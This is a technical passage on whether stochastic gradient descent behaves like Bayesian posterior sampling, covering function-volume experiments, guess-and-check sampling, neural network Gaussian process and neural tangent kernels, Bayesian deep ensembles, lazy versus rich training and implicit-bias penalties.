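The network produces a constant output whenever one hidden unit is constant and its output weight is larger than the other two combined, and many other weight settings also produce a constant output. XOR needs all three hidden units, so no output weight can be larger than the other two combined. In addition, after allowing for the signs of the output weights, no two hidden units can be wrong on the same input. Far fewer weight settings meet these conditions than produce a constant output.

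Suppose the training set contains three of the four input combinations, with the output −1 when both inputs are −1 and +1 when exactly one is +1. Only OR and XOR fit these examples, and they differ only when both inputs are +1, where OR outputs +1 and XOR outputs −1. The posterior probability is 93% for OR and 7% for XOR, because OR was 14 times as likely as XOR under the prior.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Valle-Pérez and others that found larger random networks are also strongly biased towards functions with short descriptions. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives one reason. A wide ReLU network can compute any function that a narrow one can, with its extra units switched off by large negative biases. The weights leading out of those units can then take any value. If a function needs only 10 of the 1,000 units in each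 layer, 990,000 of the million weights between two layers are free. The weights that compute the function can also vary slightly, so the function occupies a region of parameter space with positive volume.

Madhow and Wang turn this into a theorem about drawing weights uniformly from those that fit the training data. If a small network can explain the data, the number of examples a large network needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to its width, up to logarithmic factors, although its number of weights grows with the square of the width. They acknowledge that this learning rule is unrealistic, but use it to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimizer's.

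### Comparing SGD with the posterior

Mingard and colleagues asked whether SGD finds each function about as often as the posterior predicts. They used four classification tasks with two classes each:

- MNIST digits, divided into even and odd
- Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, divided into two groups of garments
- IMDb film reviews, divided into positive and negative
- a small data set of radar measurements of the ionosphere

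Mingard and colleagues defined a function by the labels it assigns to a small test set, because nobody can compare two networks on every possible image. With 100 test images and two possible labels per image, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

They estimated SGD's probabilities by training a network between 10,000 and a million times from new random weights, usually stopping as soon as it classified every training example correctly, and counting how often each set of test predictions appeared. To estimate the posterior, they replaced the network with a Gaussian process that matches the network's prior exactly only at infinite width. With squared error, they could draw outputs from the process's posterior and convert them to class labels. With log-loss, they needed a further approximation.

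The most detailed comparison used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, 10,000 MNIST training images and squared error. It took a million samples each from SGD and the Gaussian process posterior. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. For these common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average posterior probability of a function that fits the training set is about 10^−30. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

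The correlation also held for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several variants of SGD. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, raised both the posterior probability of the most accurate function and the probability that the optimizer found it. We would expect this if the architecture shapes the prior and training largely follows it.

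Mingard and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the optimizer and its settings. With Adam and log-loss on MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Multiplying the learning rate by four at the larger batch size reduced the error to 2.14% and made the probabilities of the main functions very similar to those at batch size 128. With squared error, larger batches improved generalization instead. Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. None of these changes affects P(f). Mingard and colleagues call the effects second-order because they are small compared with the many orders of magnitude that separate good functions from typical ones. An engineer choosing a batch size would still care about an effect that more than doubles the test error.

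### How much the correlation proves

The experiments compare SGD with an approximate posterior, on easy tasks with two classes and at most 100 test examples. They also measure only common functions, because a million training runs are too few to estimate the probability of a function that SGD finds once in a billion runs. Mingard and colleagues could therefore only conjecture that SGD follows the posterior among functions with high error.

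The correlation may also have a simpler explanation. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability was close to a product of one factor per image. Much of the agreement across hundreds of functions could therefore come from both methods tending to misclassify the same few images.

Agreement between SGD and the posterior was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the MNIST training labels. On a test set of 50 images, the average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the posterior. Functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the SGD runs, because SGD also found many functions that did not appear in the posterior samples.

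An informal argument about volumes offers one explanation for why SGD can resemble Bayesian sampling. The probability that SGD finds a function is proportional to the size of the function's basin of attraction, while the probability that random sampling finds it is proportional to the volume of weights that compute it. If these volumes differ by many orders of magnitude between functions, the basin sizes probably differ in the same direction, whatever the details of the optimizer. Random labels make the posterior less concentrated, so the optimizer's details matter more. On this account, SGD resembles Bayesian sampling when the posterior strongly favours a few functions.

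### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimated how likely a randomly initialized network is to behave like a trained one by measuring the region of similar behaviour around the trained weights. The region ends where the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the trained network's predictions reaches a limit, usually 0.01. They searched outward from the trained weights in a random direction to find the distance at which the region ends, and repeated this in many directions to estimate its volume.

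The volume is hard to estimate because a direction in which the region extends a distance r contributes in proportion to r^N, where N is the number of weights. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10^14,700 times as much. The few directions in which it extends furthest therefore account for almost all the volume, and a random sample is likely to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose used Adam's running averages of squared gradients to sample flat directions more often, and corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling. They also weighted each point by the density of the initialization distribution, because some regions have infinite ordinary volume. The method can still badly underestimate the volume, but the chance of overestimating it by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^−m.

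Another experiment compared two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One had an additional loss term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. It still fitted the ordinary training images, but it generalized worse and ended up in a smaller region of parameter space than the normal network. Its region had been the larger of the two until about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. In Pythia 31M, the region's volume shrank throughout training.

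These results fit the idea that functions that generalize well occupy more volume, but they don't measure how often SGD finds those functions. The size of one region also doesn't determine how much volume good solutions occupy in total. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that they can occupy most of the volume even if each region is small, provided there are enough regions.

A simple theoretical example shows why Scherlis and Belrose think SGD departs from the posterior within a single low-loss region. Near a minimum with curvature h, noiseless gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by about exp(−ht) in time t. If two directions have curvatures 1 and 4 and the same initial variance, then at t = 1 the variance in the flatter direction is exp(6), or about 400, times the variance in the steeper one, and this ratio keeps growing. With a wide prior, the posterior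 variances differ only by a factor of 4. Isotropic noise would eventually correct the ratio, but SGD's noise is stronger in steep directions. Even an algorithm with the right noise would need an unrealistically long time to sample a real network's whole posterior.

For two sets of low-loss solutions, A and B, they separate the effect of volume from everything else:

P_train(A)/P_train(B) = [P_init(A)/P_init(B)] × [D(A)/D(B)].

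Here P_init and P_train are the probabilities before and after training, and D is the average factor by which training increased the probability density within a set. If training sampled exactly from the posterior, D(A) and D(B) would be equal whenever the losses in A and B were equal. Scherlis and Belrose think it plausible that the volume ratio matters more than the density ratio, but did not measure the density ratio.

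### Drawing weights until a network fits

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) first showed on a toy problem that bad solutions exist. With a modified loss, SGD fit 11 training examples and failed on five test examples, but ordinary SGD did not find such solutions. Chiang and colleagues then ran a more direct test by applying the definition of the posterior literally. Their guess-and-check algorithm draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. Each success is an exact sample from P_B(f | S), with no need for a Gaussian process. The sampled networks had test accuracy similar to SGD's, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalization does not depend on gradient descent.

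The method is limited to tiny training sets. Random guessing labels all 32 examples in a two-class training set correctly about once in 4 billion attempts. Random networks often do better, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) argue that the comparison by Chiang and colleagues put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which produces very large outputs. Once such a network classifies its training examples correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialization, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With He initialization, SGD reached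 96.3%. Guess-and-check was unaffected, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number does not change how these ReLU networks classify an image.

They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training set perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD therefore moved from typical posterior samples towards functions that generalized better.

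Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of the networks to separate the architecture's contribution from SGD's. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD but about the same with guess-and-check, so they conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. The experiments used at most 32 training examples, and Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful when data is plentiful.

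*Neural Redshift* (2024) supports part of the original result. Guess-and-check still generalized after a change of loss function, but not after a change to an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. How well random networks that fit the data generalize therefore depends on the architecture. SGD could still improve on their generalization.

### Larger training sets and a model with exact answers

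Randomly drawn networks rarely fit larger training sets, so measuring the volume of those that do requires another method. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) uses the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. The algorithm makes small random changes to the network's weights and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The correction needed to visit all combinations equally gives the volume of each. On a small artificial problem with data arranged in spirals, most of the volume of networks that fit the training data had high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with depth.

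Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied a parallel version to networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The advantage of gradient-trained networks over typical networks that fit the data generally shrank as the training set grew. They suggest that this trend explains why Peleg and Hein found a large difference with at most 32 examples, while studies with more data found little or none. Mingard and colleagues had found that SGD matched the posterior more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

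The smaller gap is only limited evidence that SGD samples the posterior. More data rules out more functions, so any two methods that fit it can differ less. It's also unclear whether networks with weights of ±1 behave like ordinary ones in this respect.

Width and depth have clearer effects in matrix factorization, where the network multiplies several weight matrices and tries to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it predicts new measurements no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent, by contrast, is known to generalize well in such problems. For two matrices with Gaussian weights and no nonlinearity, guess-and-check fails by the same argument as for the slope in the earlier M-unit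 network. Each entry of the product is a sum of many small terms, so the entries approach independent Gaussians, and measuring some of them provides no information about the others.

Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows, for networks with no nonlinearity and a Gaussian prior rescaled to keep the product's size fixed. A long product of random matrices tends to stretch vectors mainly along one direction, so a deeper network's prior favours low-rank matrices. The same initialization rule can therefore give a useful prior in one architecture and a useless one in another, while gradient descent works in both.

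### Removing the answer from the prior

The initialization distribution meets two requirements for a prior, because it ranks functions that fit the data equally well and the programmer fixes it before training. But in Bayes' rule, a prior affects the result only through the probability it gives each function, which is multiplied by the likelihood. The initialization distribution also affects the result in other ways. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing the initial scale raised SGD's accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3% without changing the probability of any classification function.

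The earlier example of a fixed starting point showed that SGD can reach weights that have zero probability under the prior. This can also happen with random initialization. Suppose we remove from the initialization distribution the small region around the trained Pythia 31M that Scherlis and Belrose measured. The posterior would then exclude that region. But a random draw almost never lands there, so removing it would almost certainly leave every actual training run unchanged, and SGD could still reach the region from starting points outside it.

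The initialization distribution affects which function training finds through the probability it gives to the starting points from which training reaches each function. Most of those starting points compute a different function before training. P(f), the probability that a randomly initialized network computes f, can therefore predict the outcome only to the extent that the functions with the most volume in parameter space also have the largest basins of attraction. Mingard and colleagues found good agreement between volume and training outcomes on MNIST with clean labels, but much less when a fifth of the labels were random.

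## Very wide networks, where the trained ensemble can be compared with the posterior exactly

For networks of ordinary size, nobody can calculate exactly how often training finds a given function or how probable that function is under the posterior. Both calculations are possible when the hidden layers are infinitely wide and training minimizes squared error. In this limit, an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights generally does not follow the posterior.

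### Two kernels

Like the slope of the earlier network with M linear units, the output of a randomly initialized network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian as the layer gets wider. The outputs on several inputs are jointly Gaussian, so a random network is a draw from a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, and its covariance is

K(x, x′) = the average of f₀(x) f₀(x′) over initial weights,

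where f₀ is the function that the network computes before training. K is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, show how to compute it layer by layer for deep networks, and note that the result extends to convolutional and attention layers. The Gaussian process in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues was of this kind.

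Training involves a second kernel. A gradient step that changes the output at one input also changes it at others, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to all the weights. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors and the steps are very small, the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

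where the sum runs over the training examples. Normally Θ changes during training, which makes the equation hard to solve. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain why it stays constant in the infinite-width limit if the output of each layer is divided by the square root of the layer's width. Each weight then moves by a vanishing amount, although together the small changes are enough to fit the data. Θ also becomes the same for every random initialization. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe this as a "lazy" regime, which networks leave when their internal features change substantially.

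Θ is a sum of contributions from all the layers, and the last layer contributes exactly K. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, both kernels have simple formulas. If two inputs of length 1 are at an angle φ and the weights are scaled so that K(x, x) = 1, then

K = [sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ]/π and Θ = K + (π − φ) cos φ/π.

For inputs 60 degrees apart, K is 0.61 and Θ is 0.94. For identical inputs, K is 1 and Θ is 2.

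### Two answers from the same data

Let X be the training inputs, y their labels and x a new input. K_XX is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K_xX is the row of values between x and the training inputs. If the labels have no noise, the Bayesian posterior for the output at x is Gaussian, with

mean = K_xX K_XX⁻¹ y,

variance = K_xx − K_xX K_XX⁻¹ K_Xx.

The mean is a weighted sum of the labels. The variance is the prior variance minus the part that the training outputs explain.

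Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive the corresponding formulas for gradient descent. Solving the training equation shows that a fully trained network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + A(y − f₀(X)), where A = Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹.

Training therefore keeps the initial function and adds a correction, which depends on the network's initial errors on the training set. Over random initializations, the outputs at x are Gaussian, with

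mean = A y,

variance = K_xx − 2A K_Xx + A K_XX Aᵀ.

The first term of the variance is the spread of the initial output at x. The last term is the spread of the correction, and the middle term accounts for the correlation between the two.

Suppose there is one training input, with target y, and one new input. K is 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between the two, and the corresponding values of Θ are 2 and 1.4. At the new input, the posterior mean is 0.5y, while the trained ensemble's mean is (1.4/2)y = 0.7y and its variance is 1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7² = 0.79. The table also gives the posterior when Θ is the prior covariance. It shows all three calculations again for the ReLU network with inputs 60 degrees apart.

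| | Mean, illustration | Variance, illustration | Mean, ReLU | Variance, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior with prior covariance K | 0.50y | 0.75 | 0.61y | 0.63 |
| Trained ensemble | 0.70y | 0.79 | 0.47y | 0.65 |
| Posterior with prior covariance Θ | 0.70y | 1.02 | 0.47y | 1.56 |

The ensemble has the same mean as the posterior based on Θ, but its variance is much closer to that of the posterior based on K, so it matches neither. In the illustration, a label affects the prediction at the other input more under gradient descent than under Bayes' rule with K, but in the ReLU network the effect is smaller under gradient descent.

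The ensemble's variance can't be smaller than that of the posterior based on K. In the illustration, the random part of the trained network's prediction is f₀(x) − a f₀(x₁), where x₁ is the training input and a is 0.7. Its variance is 1 − a + a², which is smallest at a = 0.5, the coefficient given by Bayes' rule. The random part is uncorrelated with f₀(x₁) at that value, but at 0.7 the prediction at x still depends on the network's initial output for x₁, even though training has replaced that output with the label.

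### Could another prior match the ensemble?

A different prior might still reproduce the trained ensemble, and one does when there is only a single pair of inputs. In the illustration, using about 0.77Θ as the prior covariance gives a mean of 0.7y and a variance of 0.79.

This fails for the ReLU network, because no single Gaussian process prior works for all pairs of inputs. To match the ensemble's mean regardless of which input in a pair is labeled, the prior must have the same variance k at both inputs, and their covariance must be k times the coefficient in the mean. Matching the ensemble's variance then requires k = 0.83 for inputs 60 degrees apart, but k = 0.95 for inputs 90 degrees apart. The prior would have to change with the choice of inputs, which is not allowed because a prior is fixed in advance.

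Lee and colleagues note that gradient descent on all the layers does not, in general, sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They mention a possible exception when Θ is a constant multiple of K, as in a network with no nonlinearity and no biases. The constant then cancels in A, so A equals K_xX K_XX⁻¹ and the ensemble follows the posterior.

To test the formulas on finite networks, they trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the predictions throughout training. The posterior based on K was similar to the trained ensemble, but the difference was noticeable. The rough agreement that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and a Gaussian process posterior could therefore occur even if SGD does not sample from that posterior. The infinite-width formulas became less accurate as the training set grew,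 though making the networks wider could compensate.

The ensemble's variance doesn't depend on the labels, so it can be measured without them. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a method that trains one network to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The remaining error on a new input measures how unfamiliar that input is. They prove that in the infinite-width limit, the average squared error is twice the variance of a trained ensemble, or 1.58 in the illustration. The factor is two because the error starts as the difference between two independent random networks, so its initial covariance is 2K. They can also modify the fixed network so that the errors have the same spread as a Bayesian posterior.

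### When training samples the posterior

Training samples the posterior exactly if we freeze every layer except the last. Only the last layer then contributes to the training kernel, so Θ becomes K and the two sets of formulas match. The frozen layers still supply features, but these are random and don't adapt to the data.

This is an example of a more general method for models that are linear in their weights, which Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2017) call sample-then-optimize. Suppose a model has two weights with independent standard Gaussian priors, and the only training example has features (1, 0) and label y. Gradient descent changes the first weight until it equals y and leaves the second at its initial value, which was drawn from the prior. Under the posterior, the first weight also equals y and the second keeps its prior distribution, so each training run gives an exact posterior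 sample. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) states the result for any noiseless linear regression with more weights than examples.

With noisy labels, the method needs two changes. Take one weight with a standard Gaussian prior and one observation y with noise variance 1, so the posterior has mean y/2 and variance ½. Instead of minimizing the squared error alone, we minimize

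½(w − y)² + ½(w − w₀)²,

where w₀ is the random starting value. The minimum is at (y + w₀)/2, which has the right mean but a variance of only ¼. Adding fresh noise of variance 1 to y in each run supplies the missing ¼. Ordinary weight decay would instead pull w towards zero, so every run on the original label would end at the MAP estimate, y/2, with no spread.

Antorán Cabiscol shows that sample-then-optimize is equivalent to drawing a function from the prior and correcting it using its error on the noisy data. The formula for a trained wide network is similar, but its correction uses Θ instead of the prior's covariance. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses posterior samples to extend Bayesian linear models to larger networks and data sets.

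Other changes to training can also change the Θ answer into the K answer, including added noise and a regularizer that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) study in *A Unified Kernel for Neural Network Learning*.

### Supplying the missing randomness

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) modifies an ensemble so that it samples from a posterior even when every layer is trained. A very wide network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output. Sample-then-optimize requires the initial function of this linear model to have covariance Θ, but a randomly initialized network has covariance K. The initial function therefore lacks a random component with covariance Θ − K, which corresponds to the layers before the last.

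He and colleagues add it by hand. For each network, they draw a second set of random weights w̃, set its last layer to zero, and define

δ(x) = ∇f₀(x) · w̃.

In the infinite-width limit, δ is independent of the initial function f₀ and has exactly the missing covariance. δ stays fixed while training adjusts the network's weights until f + δ fits the labels.

In the illustration, δ has variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.9 between them. After training, it adds δ(x) − 0.7δ(x₁) to the prediction. This term has variance 1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.7² = 0.23. Adding this to the ordinary ensemble's variance of 0.79 gives 1.02, the variance of the posterior with prior covariance Θ. The mean is still 0.7y because δ has mean zero.

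The modified ensemble is therefore Bayesian, but its prior differs from the distribution over functions that random initialization produces. He and colleagues prove that, for noiseless labels, the modified ensemble's variance is at least as large as an ordinary ensemble's.

On a small regression problem with 20 training points in two clusters, the modified ensemble closely matched the posterior based on Θ, whereas ordinary ensembles were overconfident away from the data. Both kinds of ensemble were also trained on the first 700,000 flights in a large set of flight records and tested on later ones. Ordinary ensembles did slightly better on flights soon after the training period, but the modified ones did better as the data changed over the year.

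The extra uncertainty also increased the test error on MNIST digits by about 0.2%. However, when the test set included images of letters, which should not be classified as digits, the modified ensembles made far fewer confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10, with house-number images as the unfamiliar data, the modified ensembles showed no clear difference in confident mistakes.

These experiments show that more cautious predictions can help when the test data differ from the training data, but not that Θ is the correct prior covariance. He and colleagues also had to tune the scale of the classification targets, because δ can't adapt to them during training.

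### Learning rates change how labels generalize

Even in this fully solved case, the initialization distribution does only part of what a prior does. K determines the spread of the initial functions, while Θ determines how a label at one input affects predictions elsewhere. In a Gaussian process prior, a single covariance does both. Θ depends partly on the initialization, through the typical size of the weights, but also on how we train the network.

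For example, suppose the layers before the last have a learning rate c times that of the last layer. The training kernel becomes K + c(Θ − K), so the mean prediction in the illustration is

[(0.5 + 0.9c)/(1 + c)] y.

This gives 0.5y if the earlier layers are frozen, 0.7y if all layers have the same learning rate and 0.8y if the earlier layers learn three times as fast. The corresponding variances are 0.75, 0.79 and 0.84. All three ensembles start from the same distribution over functions and fit the label exactly, but only the one with frozen layers agrees with the posterior based on K.

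## Initialization scale, lazy and rich training

The formulas for very wide networks apply only to lazy training, where the neural tangent kernel Θ stays fixed. In rich training, Θ changes along with the network's features. Whether training is lazy or rich depends on the network's width and on the scale of its output or initial weights. Changing this scale can change the function that training finds, even when the initial function stays the same.

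### Why a large scale makes training lazy

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that almost any model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose f(w) = α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and is trained to output 1. The weight ends at √(1 + 1/α). The gradient of f is 2αw, so Θ = 4α²w², which grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. For α = 100, the weight moves from 1 to about 1.005, and Θ changes by 1%. For α = 0.01, the weight ends near 10, and Θ ends at 101 times its initial value.

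For squared error, Chizat and colleagues derive a general condition. Training is lazy if

‖y − f₀‖ × ‖f″‖/‖f′‖² is much less than 1,

where f₀ is the initial output, and f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the start. In the example this quantity is 1/(2α).

Larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger output scale. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^q. The initial output must stay small, so we can subtract the initial output from the network's output or pair each unit with a copy that has the opposite sign.

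Whether a wide network trains lazily depends on how its output is scaled. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of m hidden units and multiplies the sum by a factor a(m). Chizat and colleagues prove that training becomes lazy as m grows if m × a(m) grows without limit. The usual factor 1/√m meets this condition, but 1/m does not, and with 1/m the features can keep changing however wide the network is.

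### Which regime generalizes better

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained the function

F(x) = α[f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)],

where w₀ are the initial weights, so every network started with an output of zero on every input. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude and also varied the width h. The boundary between the regimes was at α proportional to 1/√h. A network with 10,000 units per layer therefore becomes lazy at a tenth of the α that a network with 100 units needs.

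They then compared test errors on 10,000 training images, divided into two classes:

| Network | Data | Regime with lower test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters, CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST reduced to its 10 main components | Rich, by a small margin |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Rich |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear, with the best results at intermediate α |

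Chizat and colleagues had also found that convolutional networks were less accurate when trained lazily, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning. The results for fully connected networks show that rich training is not always better. Its advantage can also depend on the amount of data. Geiger and colleagues cite their own later work on a convolutional network trained on p examples from MNIST, where the error fell in proportion to p^(−1/3) in the lazy regime and p^(−1/2) in the rich regime. Ten times as much data would divide the error by about 2.2 in the lazy regime and 3.2 in the rich one.

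The regimes differ more sharply on some tasks. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports that when networks were trained on a version of XOR with part of the input region held out, only those with small initial weights gave correct answers in that part. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks judged whether two symbols were the same. Rich networks reached the best possible accuracy after training on enough different symbols, while lazy ones needed much more data and were sensitive to the input dimension.

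Geiger and colleagues also used the tangent kernel from the end of training as a fixed kernel and got essentially the same test error as the trained network. A Gaussian process with this kernel as its covariance might therefore make similar predictions, but it could not serve as a prior, because rich training makes the kernel depend on the labels.

### A network with a known penalty

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) solve a model that covers both regimes. It is a "diagonal" linear network,

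f(x) = Σ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ,

which computes a linear function with slopes βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at α, so every slope starts at 0.

Assume that the steps are very small, so that training follows a smooth path called gradient flow. If gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ, then

duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ.

The logarithms of uᵢ and vᵢ change by equal and opposite amounts. Calling the total change sᵢ, we get uᵢ = α exp(sᵢ) and vᵢ = α exp(−sᵢ), and therefore

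βᵢ = 2α² sinh(2sᵢ).

Each training example contributes to the gradient in proportion to its input, so the vector s is a weighted sum of the training inputs. That is exactly the condition for β to minimize the penalty

Q_α(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2),

among all slopes that fit the data. The derivative of Q_α with respect to βᵢ is arcsinh(βᵢ/(2α²)), which equals 2sᵢ.

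For large α, q(z) is approximately z²/4, so gradient flow finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared slopes. For small α, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|. The penalty divided by log(1/α²) approaches the sum of the absolute values of the slopes, so gradient flow favours solutions with few nonzero slopes.

Take a single training example with x = (1, 2) and y = 1. Then β₁ = 2α² sinh(c) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(2c), and we choose c so that β₁ + 2β₂ = 1:

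| α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Large-α limit | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.421 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 |
| Small-α limit | 0 | 0.500 |

All these networks fit the example exactly, but their predictions for the new input (1, 0) range from 0.2 to 0.

The difference matters most when there are many inputs and only a few are relevant. If r of d slopes are nonzero, Woodworth and colleagues explain, the number of examples needed is proportional to r log d for the small-α solution and to d for the large-α solution. But α may have to be exponentially small to get close to the absolute-value penalty, and training is slow when the weights start near zero. They therefore suggest using the largest α whose solution still generalizes. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard initializations were at the edge of the lazy regime.

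The analysis assumes squared error. A log-loss never reaches zero, and the weights keep growing. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that, in this case, a network initialized at a larger scale must fit its training set more closely before it leaves the lazy regime.

### Identical initial functions, different results

Every row of the table starts from the same function, f(x) = 0, so the distribution over initial functions puts probability 1 on it whatever α is. Like the fixed starting point discussed earlier, this distribution can't be the prior, and it can't explain why the learned slopes depend on α. The same objection applies to the networks of Geiger and colleagues, which also started from zero output. In terms of the two kernels for wide networks, K is zero here, and the generalization comes entirely from Θ and how it changes.

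We can build a prior from the penalty instead. For any positive number k, let

p(β) ∝ exp(−k Q_α(β)).

This is a proper distribution that does not depend on the data. Among the slopes that fit the data exactly, it gives the highest density to those that gradient flow finds. It is close to a Gaussian for large α and close to a Laplace distribution for small α.

However, we could write down this prior only after solving the training dynamics, and a different optimizer could require a different prior. The value of k is also arbitrary, because it doesn't affect which slopes have the highest density. Gradient flow therefore determines a posterior mode but gives no information about the posterior's spread.

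The penalty also differs from the distance to the initial weights. For α = 0.1, the nearest weights that fit the example give slopes of about (0.026, 0.487), but gradient flow ends at (0.067, 0.467). In deeper networks, the penalty differs from weight decay too. With D layers, weight decay amounts to the penalty on |βᵢ|^(2/D) described earlier, but Woodworth and colleagues prove that in diagonal networks, gradient flow from small weights still leads to the ordinary absolute-value penalty for every D ≥ 2.

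The relative sizes of the initial weights also affect the solution, except in the small-α limit. Suppose u₁ and v₁ start at 2α while u₂ and v₂ start at α. The large-α solution changes from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.25), but the small-α solution is still (0, 0.5).

### When gradient flow has a fixed penalty

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, generalize the diagonal network to other ways of computing slopes β from weights. They ask when we can write training as

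d∇R(β)/dt = −∇L(β)

for some convex function R. This is called a mirror flow. If a linear model trained this way ends up fitting the data exactly, it minimizes R among all solutions. In the diagonal network, R is Q_α.

Li and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, such an R exists if moving the weights along the gradient of one slope and then another leads to the same weights as the reverse order. R then depends only on the initial weights and the way the weights determine the slopes, and not on the data. The order does not matter in the diagonal network because each slope has its own pair of weights.

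Matrix factorization does not meet this condition. For example, suppose two weights a and b start at (a, b) = (1, 0) and produce a matrix with entries a², ab and b². Following the gradient of a² can double a without changing b. Following the gradient of ab for a certain time takes (1, 0) to (√2, 1), and following it for the same time takes (2, 0) to (2√2, 2). If we double a first, the weights end at (2√2, 2) and b² is 4. If we double a last, they end at (2√2, 1) and b² is 1.

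Li and colleagues use this failure to prove that gradient flow on a factorized matrix is not, in general, a mirror flow for any R. Their proof allows the loss to change during training, so it does not rule out a penalty for every ordinary problem with a fixed loss. They also prove a converse, that gradient flow can reproduce any mirror flow if β is computed from the weights in a suitable way. A wide range of convex penalties can therefore come from the parametrization alone.

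### A problem where every norm diverges

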